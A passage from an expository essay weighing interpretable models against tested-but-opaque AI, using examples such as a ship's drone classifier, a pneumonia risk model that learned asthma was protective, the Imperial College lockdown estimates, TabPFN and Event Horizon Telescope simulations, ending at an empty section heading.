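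Koch proposes enclosing data-driven algorithms in model-based ones, which reason from stated assumptions in the Bayesian way. In the earlier ship example, suppose tests show that the camera's network answers "drone" for 80% of drones and 10% of birds. Engineers could then enter that answer in the Bayesian calculation as a fourth observation with a ratio of 8, whatever confidence the network reports. The odds of a drone would rise from 1.33 to about 10.7, and the probability from 0.57 to 0.91. The officer still couldn't follow the network's inner steps, but could see exactly how much the camera had added, and a wrong answer of "drone" could never multiply the odds by more than 8. The ratio is only as reliable as the tests, though, and it is too high if the birds that fool the radar also tend to fool the camera.

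Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, extends the idea to law and describes building a "box" around automation in weapon systems. Engineers would turn some rules of engagement into fixed limits, such as a no-fly zone or a minimum probability below which the system cannot attack automatically. Koch acknowledges that nobody knows how to turn the legal principle of proportionality into an algorithm, and that a probability threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in every 100 attacks is acceptable. A threshold also gives little protection if the system's probabilities are wrong.

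The demonstrator lets air force officers try out such a system for the Future Combat Air System, a European programme that combines crewed jets with drones. In the simplified scenario, an operator controls the sensors on a drone flying ahead of the jets and has to find and identify vehicles that support enemy air defences. The operator does this both with and without AI, for comparison. The AI highlights objects on the screen and labels each with a vehicle type and a level of certainty. Before confirming a target, the operator can open a dialogue that offers:

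- a magnified image of the object, with the parts that the AI recognised highlighted
- the sensor that "tipped the scales" towards classifying the object as hostile, with a level of confidence for each type of sensor
- a check against the rules of engagement, as far as fixed rules can provide one.

The display of each sensor's contribution resembles the log-odds table for the drone. The highlighted image is a post-hoc explanation of the kind Rudin distrusts, so Koch's design relies partly on a method she would avoid. It also can't protect an operator from every error in the recognition software. FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* records that clever camouflage can deceive the software.

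Koch (2024), in *Information Fusion for Defence*, says that full explainability "seems to be an unfulfillable promise" and that explanation methods may sometimes turn a black box into a grey one. By June 2026 he was giving data-driven models more credit than in the earlier paper, which said neural networks were always the "second-best" solution. He told Jürgen Dickmann, an adviser to the trade publication Driving Vision News, that data-driven models can deliver breakthroughs where physical models reach their limits, for example with complex radio signals or the chemical sensors known as electronic noses. He still thinks it is usually better to use experts' knowledge than to learn it again from data when they can already describe a process precisely in mathematics. Asked how to win approval for a system whose behaviour nobody can prove in advance, he recommended tracing and accounting for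 the training data and clearly defining who is responsible.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

Rich Caruana, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, often describes a case in which a readable model revealed a danger that test scores had missed. In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die (about one in ten did), so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients sent home with antibiotics. Caruana (2017) recalls that a neural network was the most accurate method, but the researchers judged it unsafe for patients and instead used logistic regression, a simple weighted sum.

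They did so because of a rule in another model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes a rule-based model trained on the same data. It was less accurate than the network but easy to read, and it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so they treated these patients aggressively, often in intensive care, and people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. If a hospital sent these patients home because of their low risk scores, it would withhold the treatment that had made the scores low.

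Testing on held-out patients wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care. The rule accurately predicted who dies under existing treatment, but using it to decide who needs treatment would have been dangerous. Nobody had read the rule in the network itself, but a network trained on the same records could easily have learned it, along with other patterns that no readable model had revealed.

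In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to pneumonia with a generalised additive model. If *p* is the probability of death, the model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each input, such as age, has its own curve *f*, and some pairs of inputs have a joint one. A doctor can look at each curve on a graph. The contributions add up in log-odds, as they did for the drone, but here an algorithm fitted the curves to data, and nobody stated a prior and likelihood for each. Caruana reports in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that people could easily recognise the misleading patterns in this model and remove them. They can set asthma's contribution to zero without changing anything else. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not work, because the model could learn the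 same pattern from an input such as an inhaler prescription.

Catching the error depended as much on the doctors' knowledge as on the readable rule. Anyone would doubt that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but the doctors at the meeting might have missed an equally harmful rule that sounded plausible.

### The dispute about lockdowns

In 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues, mostly at Imperial College London, used a Bayesian model to estimate how much government measures had slowed Covid-19 in 11 European countries. They worked backwards from reported deaths to estimate the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* describes reported deaths as more reliable than reported cases.

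*The coronavirus response* gives their two most famous results: the measures together averted about 3.1 million deaths, and lockdown cut transmission by 81% (range 75% to 87%). The Belgian state used these results in a legal case to defend its Covid policy.

The finding about lockdown depended on how the model allowed *R* to change, and *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* identifies the assumptions involved. *R* could change only on the dates when a government introduced a measure, so it couldn't change after lockdown. Governments had introduced the measures so close together that the data on deaths gave little information about which one had worked, so the model used a prior that favoured a few large changes in *R* over several small ones.

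Suppose a government brings in three measures within ten days and *R* falls by 80%. One measure could have cut it by 80% while the other two did nothing, or each could have cut it by about 42%. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, and the delay varies from person to person, so the death figures may fit both explanations almost equally well. A prior that gives more probability to a few large changes will then favour the first explanation, and the model will attribute nearly all of the fall to one measure.

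The critique reached a different conclusion about Britain, where its reconstruction suggested that fatal infections were already falling before the full lockdown. Both analyses used the same estimates of the time from infection to death, so those estimates couldn't explain the difference. Because the assumptions were public, a critic could rule out that explanation and examine others.

Kristian Soltesz and colleagues published a separate criticism in *Nature* in December 2020. They ran simulations with the original code and concluded that the model could not reliably measure the effect of each intervention, though they accepted that the interventions together had slowed the virus. Flaxman and colleagues defended their analysis in a published reply. In their original paper, they had said that the measures other than lockdown came too close together in time for their effects to be separated.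 The critics disputed the exception for lockdown.

The dispute supports the argument for stating a model's assumptions, because outsiders could find the ones that mattered, change them and rerun the model. But finding the disputed prior didn't settle which prior was right. The criticism in *Nature* also came about seven months after the journal published the estimates, and people had already accessed the paper 250,000 times by June 2020.

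### How much accuracy inspectability costs

Rudin's claim that inspectable models lose little accuracy is most convincing for tables of measured variables, such as age, income and blood pressure, because each column already means something. Even for these tables, the loss depends on which inspectable model one chooses. Caruana and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that simple methods, such as logistic regression, single decision trees and naive Bayes, are often significantly less accurate than complex ones. The original drone calculation used naive Bayes.

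In a comparison published in 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of modern additive model against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and inspectability.

Deep networks have become better at handling data in tables too. For about twenty years the strongest method was usually boosted decision trees, which add together many small trees. In January 2025 Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a new version of TabPFN, a deep network for tables, outperformed all previous methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest alternatives tuned for four hours.

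TabPFN complicates the contrast between Bayesian models and deep networks, because its developers trained a deep network to approximate Bayesian prediction. They wrote a program that generates artificial tables, and this program plays the part of the prior. They generated millions of tables, hid some of the answers in each, and trained the network to predict the hidden answers from the rest. The best possible prediction in this exercise is

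$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Here *D* is the table, *x* is a new case, *y* is its unknown answer and *θ* is a process that might have generated the table. The formula averages the predictions of all these processes, giving more weight to those that the table makes more probable. TabPFN approximates this average in one pass through its layers, without the random draws that conventional Bayesian software often needs.

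TabPFN is approximately Bayesian, and a statistician can read the program that generated its artificial training tables and object to it. But TabPFN's weights are as hard to interpret as those of other deep networks, so an operator who wants to know how much two missed payments counted toward a prediction would need a post-hoc explanation.

Results were more mixed in TabArena, a benchmark that Nick Erickson and colleagues launched in 2025. Boosted trees were still competitive, but neural networks like TabPFN did best on the smaller datasets. A bank or hospital with a few thousand records may therefore give up more accuracy by choosing an inspectable model than Rudin's examples suggest. It can check by testing an inspectable model and an opaque one on its own data.

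Images are a harder case for Rudin's position. A single pixel means nothing, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless, and she accepts that deep learning brought large gains in this field. Her answer is a deep network with an extra layer of prototypes. To identify a bird, this network compares parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are the actual calculation rather than a post-hoc account of it. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones her colleagues adapted to make them. But the ordinary layers underneath, which determine what counts as similar, are still opaque.

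No inspectable model performs nearly as well as large deep networks at open-ended language tasks, such as translating, summarising or answering questions on any subject. A model that counts words can still be adequate for a narrow task such as filtering spam. A hospital could also have a network extract symptoms from a doctor's notes and pass them to an additive model. Staff could then inspect how the additive model used the symptoms, but not how the network extracted them.

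### What it costs to build an inspectable model

Rudin concedes that inspectable models take more work. Someone who knows the field has to decide what would count as inspectable and which inputs are meaningful. Finding the best simple model is also a hard computing problem. The algorithm behind the three-rule list searches for the model *f* with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

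If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most lists without checking them, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. This kind of work can be hard to do by hand. One of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables to build a points table before an algorithm helped him finish it.

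She argues that for high-stakes decisions the harm from a flawed model outweighs this effort, although many organisations have no analysts with the right training. The harms and benefits of an opaque model also fall on different people. A company can sell an opaque model's predictions one at a time, but it would struggle to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. If a wrong prediction keeps a prisoner in jail longer, the company loses nothing.

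Rudin thinks only policy can resolve this conflict. She proposes that governments prohibit opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an inspectable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report the accuracy of inspectable alternatives. The prohibition could affect products such as COMPAS and perhaps some credit scores. It would not stop a hospital from using an opaque network to read scans if no inspectable model could match its performance.

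## The case that tested reliability is enough for trust

Computational reliabilists don't think opacity alone is a reason for distrust. Most people trust a thermometer because it has a good record, though few could explain how it works. On the reliabilists' view, a watch officer may trust a well-tested network that classifies an object as a drone for the same reason.

### What computational reliabilists claim

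Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed the view for computer simulations in response to a sceptical problem. Humphreys argued that nobody can check every step behind most results in computational science. If people had to do so before believing a result, nobody would be justified in believing most of them. Durán and Formanek therefore reject this requirement. Adapting Alvin Goldman's theory of justified belief, they argue that people are justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results, such as that the Arctic will warm, when they believe it because of a reliable simulation.

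A reliable process tends to produce many more true beliefs than false ones, so one success doesn't make a process reliable. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next one will probably be good too. The drinker has much less reason to expect another good cup if the machine is unreliable and the first was luck.

Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the view to medical AI in 2021. In their definition, researchers may believe an AI system's results because the algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). They added that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief without settling what the doctor should do.

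In Goldman's theory, the believer doesn't have to know that the process is reliable. But Durán and Formanek argue that anyone who cites a test as evidence that a simulation is reliable must also have reasons to think the test is reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may start by placing households at random. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, even if the rest of the program is perfect. The generator therefore needs evidence of its own, and so does whatever supplies that evidence. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

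They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

- verification, which checks that a program correctly solves its equations, and validation, which compares its results with the world
- robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models and see whether they agree
- the history of successes and failures with the method
- expert knowledge, which is weak on its own because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic.

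These sources give less support to a deep network than to a typical simulation. A programmer can verify a climate simulation against the equations behind it, but there are no equations for what a drone looks like. Verification can show only that the network's software trains and runs as designed, so most of the evidence has to come from validation. Robustness analysis is also harder. Durán and Formanek cite a comparison of two simulations of influenza in Italy, one following individual people and the other following movement between populations. Agreement between such different models is good evidence, although it couldn't expose an error in the starting conditions, which the two models shared. Networks trained on the same photographs have much more in common than these two models, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

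It also matters which cases a model gets right. Suppose the ship's network correctly labels 95% of drones and 95% of birds. Given 100 drones and 900 birds, it will label 95 of the drones and 45 of the birds as drones. It is then correct for 95% of all contacts but only 68% of those it labels as drones. If only 2% of contacts are drones, the second figure falls to 28%. An officer deciding whether to trust a "drone" label needs that figure, which can't be determined from overall accuracy alone.

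### Relying on what nobody fully understands

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque models against the view that accuracy is not enough. On that view, a system or the expert using it must also justify each recommendation by medical principles and the causes at work in the patient. London replied that doctors don't hold their own treatments to that standard. They accept a drug when trials show that it works, often before they know its mechanism. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports a similar argument about aspirin, which doctors used successfully as a painkiller without understanding how it worked. Doctors also once had an elaborate but mistaken theory of why bloodletting worked, so a convincing explanation is no substitute for a trial.

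But the usual test of a network is weaker than a drug trial. A trial compares the outcomes of patients who receive a drug with those of similar patients who don't. Testing a network on held-out records shows only how often its predictions match those records. The dangerous rule about asthma and pneumonia would have passed such a test. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors did not.

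Some writers have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", because patients could die if less accurate systems are used. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) raises a different objection, that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. Designers then have a reason to build the interpretable system, since an accurate system helps no patients if clinicians won't use it.

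Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust in people or machines has never required transparency. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. A dog's owner often trusts the dog more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist understands dog behavior far better. Wood concludes that such trust comes mainly from familiarity. He thinks an opaque weapon system could earn it by working in every test and by holding back when a target is unclear or civilians are near.

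In place of transparency, Wood asks operators to act as "handlers", like the soldiers who work with military dogs. Handlers would take part in training the system, learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick or break it. They would then use it in the field, help technicians find faults afterwards and answer for what it does. They would also learn that nobody can be sure how the system will behave in a new environment. In a related paper, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) ask for good judgment, good character and a minimum knowledge of how the system works. In their example, software labels an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator who reviews the video sees the mistake. If the same software controls an autonomous weapon, there may be nobody who can stop it.

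A handler's familiarity is an informal test record, so it has the same limits as other test records. It may also be less useful with a network than with a dog. Wood notes that dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, while AI systems fail because of programming errors, electronic warfare or bad data, and one fault can spread across many networked weapons. A handler can see that a dog is frightened, but people often can't see the small changes to a picture that mislead a network. Wood hopes handlers will develop well-trained "gut feelings" about networks, but he presents no experiments on whether they can predict a network's mistakes.

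### Four conditions from black hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder set stricter terms for relying on opaque methods. They studied the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together produce images of black holes. The telescopes capture only part of the signal, so many different images fit the data, and software has to fill in the gaps. Analysis can take years. For example, in 2024 the collaboration published an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from data collected in 2018. Machine learning could speed up the work, but nobody can check the resulting images against the black hole itself.

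Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions:

1. The training data must be varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers must keep track of any bias that their choices introduce.
3. They must test the method where people already have results from other sources.
4. The method's results must agree with those of independent methods.

Doboszewski and Elder think the first three conditions are enough for familiar work, such as monitoring already-imaged black holes at the same resolution. For anything new, they also require agreement with independent methods. For example, a technique called PRIMO produced an image of the M87 black hole that was twice as sharp as the original, but they would not rely on the extra detail. PRIMO isn't a deep network, but it fills in fine detail using patterns from simulations, which can be opaque themselves. Its developers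 also relied on an estimate of the black hole's mass that came partly from the original image, so agreement between the two images would be weak evidence that either is right.

The conditions are easier to meet in a search for asteroids, which leave trails across photographs from the Hubble Space Telescope. Over a year, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails in the telescope's archive. Sandor Kruk and colleagues used the volunteers' answers to train a deep network with AutoML, a Google service, and then ran the network on the full archive. It found 2,487 new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. Of these, 670 matched known objects. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the network's opacity was no reason to doubt the results, because people had checked the training data and the final output.

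The scientists did not confirm the other 786 trails, nearly a third of the total. The result was reliable because experts examined what the network found, so the case is weaker evidence for trusting a network's answer on its own. Examining those trails also can't reveal any that the network missed. Finding those would require searching a sample of the photographs in which it found nothing. Missing an asteroid usually does little harm compared with missing a drone, which could destroy a ship. Doboszewski and Elder describe astronomy as a low-stakes field and accept that there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in criminal sentencing.

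### What a good test score can hide

A network that does well in tests can still fail in use if the test data don't resemble the data it is used on. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that could estimate from a single galaxy how much matter a simulated universe contained, to within about 10%. When researchers trained it on galaxies from one set of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another, and vice versa. Because the network was opaque, they couldn't easily tell what it had learned.

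Reliabilists can reply that a test record supports belief only under conditions like those of the test. Durán and Formanek's account of validation includes checking whether a model is accurate enough under the conditions of its intended use. The reply is fair, but it requires someone to notice when conditions change. They may not be able to tell from the network's confidence scores, which can stay high on unfamiliar inputs.

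Two networks with the same test score may behave differently in use. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, called this problem *underspecification*. They trained groups of networks that differed only in random choices made during training. The networks in each group scored almost equally on ordinary test data but differed on harder tests, such as eye scans from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two networks that each mislabel 50 of 1,000 pictures of drones and birds are both 95% accurate, but if they mislabel different pictures, they disagree on 100 of them.

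Rudin finds it hopeful that many models can be equally accurate, because one of them may be simple. For a reliabilist, it means that a test record applies only to the network that was tested, and that another network trained in the same way needs its own tests. Engineers can add tests for unusual cameras, bad weather and other difficult conditions, but they will still miss differences that nobody thought to test for.

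A network may also succeed by using an irrelevant cue. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so a network could raise its score just by identifying the hospital. The networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals not in the training data.

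A reliabilist can accept that the cue is harmless while it works, and recommend testing the network at a new hospital before anyone relies on it there. That test can expose the weakness without anyone looking inside the network. But people have to suspect the right kind of cue to design the test, and this is easier with a model they can read. Doctors objected to the asthma rule because they could see it. Inspection is therefore useful even to someone who thinks only reliability matters, because it helps people decide what to test.

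Updates can also void the evidence that a system is reliable. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases in which a new version of a model gives a different answer to the same input and expert users can't say why. Suppose an officer has learned over several months that the camera's network often mistakes gulls for drones in rain. Engineers retrain it, and it now handles gulls well but misses small drones at dusk. Its overall accuracy may be the same, but the officer's experience is out of date, and relying on it may be dangerous.

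Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways operators can fail to learn about such changes. Developers may not have recorded the change, the operator may not be able to reach the record in time, or the record may be too technical to use. A doctor treating an emergency can't stop to read update notes. Developers can't stop updating, because a model may get worse as the world changes. They also can't send a notice about every small change without overwhelming users.

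They propose that developers set thresholds and tell users about any change large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. The European Union's AI Act already requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after some major changes, but retraining can alter a system's answers without requiring one. The proposal would help with changes that developers measure. In the gull example, a threshold on overall accuracy would not trigger a warning, so the developers would have to measure accuracy separately for rain and dusk.

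### Finding a hypothesis and justifying a belief

Some uses of an opaque model don't require its answers to be reliable enough to believe. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies an old distinction between how people arrive at an idea and what justifies believing it. Duede argues that scientists can use an opaque network to find promising ideas without losing rigour, provided they justify the ideas by other means.

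His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature, but they didn't know what the connection was. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably something to find. They then worked out which measurements affected the predictions most and used these to define a new quantity, the slope. They tested a first conjecture, found counterexamples, revised it and proved the following theorem:

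$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here *σ* is the signature of the knot *K*, vol and inj are two more geometric measurements, and *c* is a constant. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be just as sound if the mathematicians had guessed the formula.

Duede also describes a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It gave a higher score to a place that had an aftershock than to one that didn't 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. By comparing its predictions with known physical quantities, researchers found three that explained nearly all of the variation and that geophysicists had not considered relevant. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported in *Nature* that a logistic regression with two parameters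 predicted aftershocks equally well. Researchers may therefore not have needed a deep network to make the predictions, but this doesn't count against the physical quantities they found by using one.

Duede is much less optimistic when a network's output is itself the finding or the basis for a high-stakes decision. He says accuracy on test data usually falls short of the standard of justification in most scientific disciplines, and that nobody has yet established another basis for trusting such outputs without understanding the network. This conflicts directly with computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek would point to their four sources of evidence, but for a deep network most of that evidence is a record of past success, which Duede considers too weak.

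The asteroid search fits Duede's distinction because the network flagged possible trails and the scientists then confirmed them. A watch officer can sometimes work the same way, by treating the network's answer as a reason to pick up binoculars. An officer who has only ten seconds to decide and no other evidence has to rely on the network's track record.

### Where independent checks exist

Reliabilism is most convincing where similar cases come up often and people soon find out whether the model was right. For example, a laboratory can examine tissue from a suspected tumour and compare the result with the network's answer. Feedback is less complete in lending. A bank eventually learns which borrowers default, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

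Reliability in rare events is hard to test because there are too few cases. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 cases, engineers need about 30,000 independent test cases without a failure, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the event happens twice a year, they will never collect that many. They can simulate more cases, but the value of those tests depends on how accurate the simulation is.

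Past performance is a poor guide to how a network will perform against an adversary. An enemy who wants to fool the ship's network will look for the pictures it gets wrong and use them repeatedly. A network that classifies 99% of test pictures correctly could then be wrong about every drone the enemy sends.

A first-time event has no earlier cases to test against, so the best available check is usually agreement between independent methods, as Doboszewski and Elder recommend. The ship's officers can catch some mistakes by comparing its radar, microphone and camera, but a new kind of drone with flapping wings might cause errors in all three. The Bayesian model would also be untested on such a drone. The officers could at least see that its figures for drones came from older types and replace them, although they would have little evidence for the new numbers.

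## The case that statistical models can be opaque too

The drone calculation has only four numbers, and people decided in advance what each would mean. Some critics think it is easy to follow for those two reasons, not because it uses Bayes' theorem. They think a Bayesian model with millions of parts would be as hard to follow as a deep network.

### Labels do no mathematical work

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). He thinks probabilistic models look easy to interpret mainly because of the names on their parts. His example is a small network of causes of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made famous. The season affects how likely it is to rain and how likely someone is to run a sprinkler. Either can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The whole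 model is a product of five terms:

$$P(\text{season})\,P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\,P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain, sprinkler})\,P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet})$$

Suppose it is summer, when the probability of rain is 0.1 and the probability that the sprinkler has been on is 0.4. If either has happened, the pavement is wet with probability 0.9, and otherwise it is dry. Someone then sees that the pavement is wet. The probability of rain rises to

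$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.6)} = \frac{0.09}{0.414} \approx 0.22$$

If that person learns that the sprinkler was on, the probability of rain falls back to 0.10, because the sprinkler explains the water. A sensible person would reason the same way, so the model seems transparent.

Now replace the names with random strings:

$$P(\text{k3})\,P(\text{w9}\mid\text{k3})\,P(\text{b2}\mid\text{k3})\,P(\text{f7}\mid\text{w9, b2})\,P(\text{t5}\mid\text{f7})$$

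Observing f7 still raises the probability of w9 from 0.10 to 0.22, and learning b2 still brings it back to 0.10. Nobody could tell from these numbers that w9 stands for rain. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe his sleep. The season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much work he does the next day.

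Wentworth argues that interpreting a probabilistic model takes the same kind of work as interpreting a deep network. In a deep network, researchers might look for a unit that responds reliably to trees. In a probabilistic model, they would have to ignore the names of the nodes and work out what each one corresponds to in the world, because labelling a node "tree" doesn't make it track trees. He suggests that we may be lucky that deep learning is winning, since its unlabelled units at least don't give people a false sense that they understand them.

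His argument is much stronger for quantities that a model infers than for those that people measure directly. The label "speed" in the ship's model plays no part in the arithmetic, but the officers know from it where the number came from. Engineers can also fly a drone at a known speed and check whether the tracking filter gets it right. If a statistician instead added a node called "hostile intent" and let software estimate it from a contact's course and height, the node might mostly respond to the wind. Names can also mislead when the data are real, since a "reoffending" score that analysts fitted to arrest records predicts arrests rather than reoffending.

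### Replies to the labels argument

Several people who replied to Wentworth agreed that large probabilistic models would be hard to read but thought his title went too far. One argued that if a probabilistic model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and a deep network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is obviously easier to interpret. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the ratio is the same, but nobody can read either. This commenter expected any probabilistic model with general intelligence to be too large to read.

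Another reply to Wentworth's post expresses doubt that flexible probabilistic models would be smaller. A modeller can use far fewer parameters only if they understand the process well enough to simplify it, or if the data are too noisy to support more detail. Many high-stakes decisions may involve such noisy data, which would help explain why Rudin's three rules predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS.

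Another objection is that a Bayesian model's inference procedure is known even when the meaning of its variables isn't. If researchers studied a deep network for years and discovered that it was running a standard Bayesian inference algorithm on a huge set of variables, they would count this as great progress, even if they couldn't say what the variables meant. Anyone who builds the Bayesian model directly knows this from the start. A reader of the scrambled network can't tell what w9 is, but does know that 0.22 is its probability given f7, under assumptions the reader can inspect. Nobody knows even that much about the 0.58 that unit 311 produced in the ship's image network. Wentworth said he at least partly accepted this objection, but added that a network of variables without the inference algorithm has much the same structure as a neural network.

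Others thought he had misidentified the cause of opacity. An engineer could choose a meaning for every unit of a small neural network, set the weights by hand and end up with something readable. If software learned a Bayesian network with a billion intermediate nodes, nobody would have time to name them, and the result would be a black box. On this view, opacity depends mainly on whether people design a model or software learns it from data. This explains why Bayesian models are usually easier to read in practice, since statisticians still design most of them by hand. They could lose this advantage if software took over the design.

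### A linear model can be harder to follow than a small network

A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. People often cite it as the standard example of an interpretable model, but Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that this depends on what they mean by "interpretable". He distinguishes three meanings:

- **Simulatability.** A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
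- **Decomposability.** Every input, parameter and step has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency.** People understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, because nobody can give such a proof for modern deep networks. But a linear model with 5,000 inputs needs 5,000 multiplications for each prediction, far more than a very small neural network. Lipton thinks very long rule lists and deep decision trees can also be less transparent than a compact network.

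Linear models can lose decomposability when analysts try to make them more accurate. A deep network can often use raw measurements, such as a patient's hourly heart rate. To be about as accurate, a linear model may need hundreds of constructed inputs, such as the trend in heart rate over six hours divided by its variability. Lipton and his colleagues found that linear models of hospital data came close to a deep network only by using inputs that were hard to interpret. A doctor can read the coefficient of such an input but will have little idea what it means.

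Even the coefficient of a familiar input can mislead. Lipton's example is flu vaccination, which can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes age and other signs of vulnerability. These invented figures show how that happens:

| People who caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 96 of 800 (12%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| 65 or under | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
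| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Vaccinated people can have less flu among both the young and the old but more flu overall, if most of them are old and old people get flu more often. A model without age will then give vaccination a coefficient that raises the predicted risk, and adding age will reverse the coefficient's sign. Both coefficients describe the data correctly. A doctor has to know what else is in the model to interpret either one, and this becomes very difficult with hundreds of related inputs. A Bayesian version has the same problem, since a prior on each coefficient doesn't change what the coefficient means.

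Lipton's comparison shows that knowing what type of model a bank or hospital uses isn't enough to tell whether anyone can follow it. The deep networks in use are still hard to follow, though, because a network small enough to work through by hand would be useless for a task like classifying scans.

### Black hole simulations that failed for unknown reasons

One of Wentworth's critics, who works on probabilistic programming, argued that very large models can stay readable if people build them by hand. The critic's example was GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread around the world. Perhaps no one person understands all of such a program, but people wrote each part for a purpose and can explain it.

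That doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain how the parts behave together. Doboszewski and Elder describe a failure that puzzled the Event Horizon Telescope team in 2022, when it compared simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with observations. The simulations use equations from physics to follow hot, magnetised gas around the black hole. Scientists chose the simulations' assumptions and wrote them down, although these are not Bayesian models. The analysis involved no machine learning.

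The team listed eleven facts that a good simulation should reproduce. Five came from the telescope's own data, including the size of the source, and four came from other observations, such as its size at a longer wavelength. The last two were about how much the source varies over time. No standard simulation reproduced all eleven, although two consistently reproduced the nine that didn't involve variability. The team then tried changing the standard assumptions, for example by tilting the disc of gas or having winds from nearby stars supply it. Six of the new simulations passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the team ran it for longer.

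The team could not say what was wrong. The physics might be incomplete, one of the eleven facts might be a faulty measurement, the team might have applied a test incorrectly, or the software might predict one of the quantities badly for numerical reasons. The ship's officers could change one assumption and recalculate in seconds, but these simulations take a lot of computing and their assumptions interact. Ten assumptions with two options each give 1,024 combinations. The tests are also circular, because scientists compare the simulations with properties of the black hole that they partly infer from simulations.

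Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because scientists can't tell which features account for their successes and failures. This stretches the word somewhat, since even a perfect understanding of the software would not have revealed any error in the measurements. But part of the difficulty lay in the simulations, because nobody could trace a particular assumption to its effect on the output. Similar simulations of the black hole in M87 caused less trouble, and the team could identify a clear group that matched the observations. So the same kind of model can be traceable enough for one object and not for another.

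### Secret code in DNA analysis

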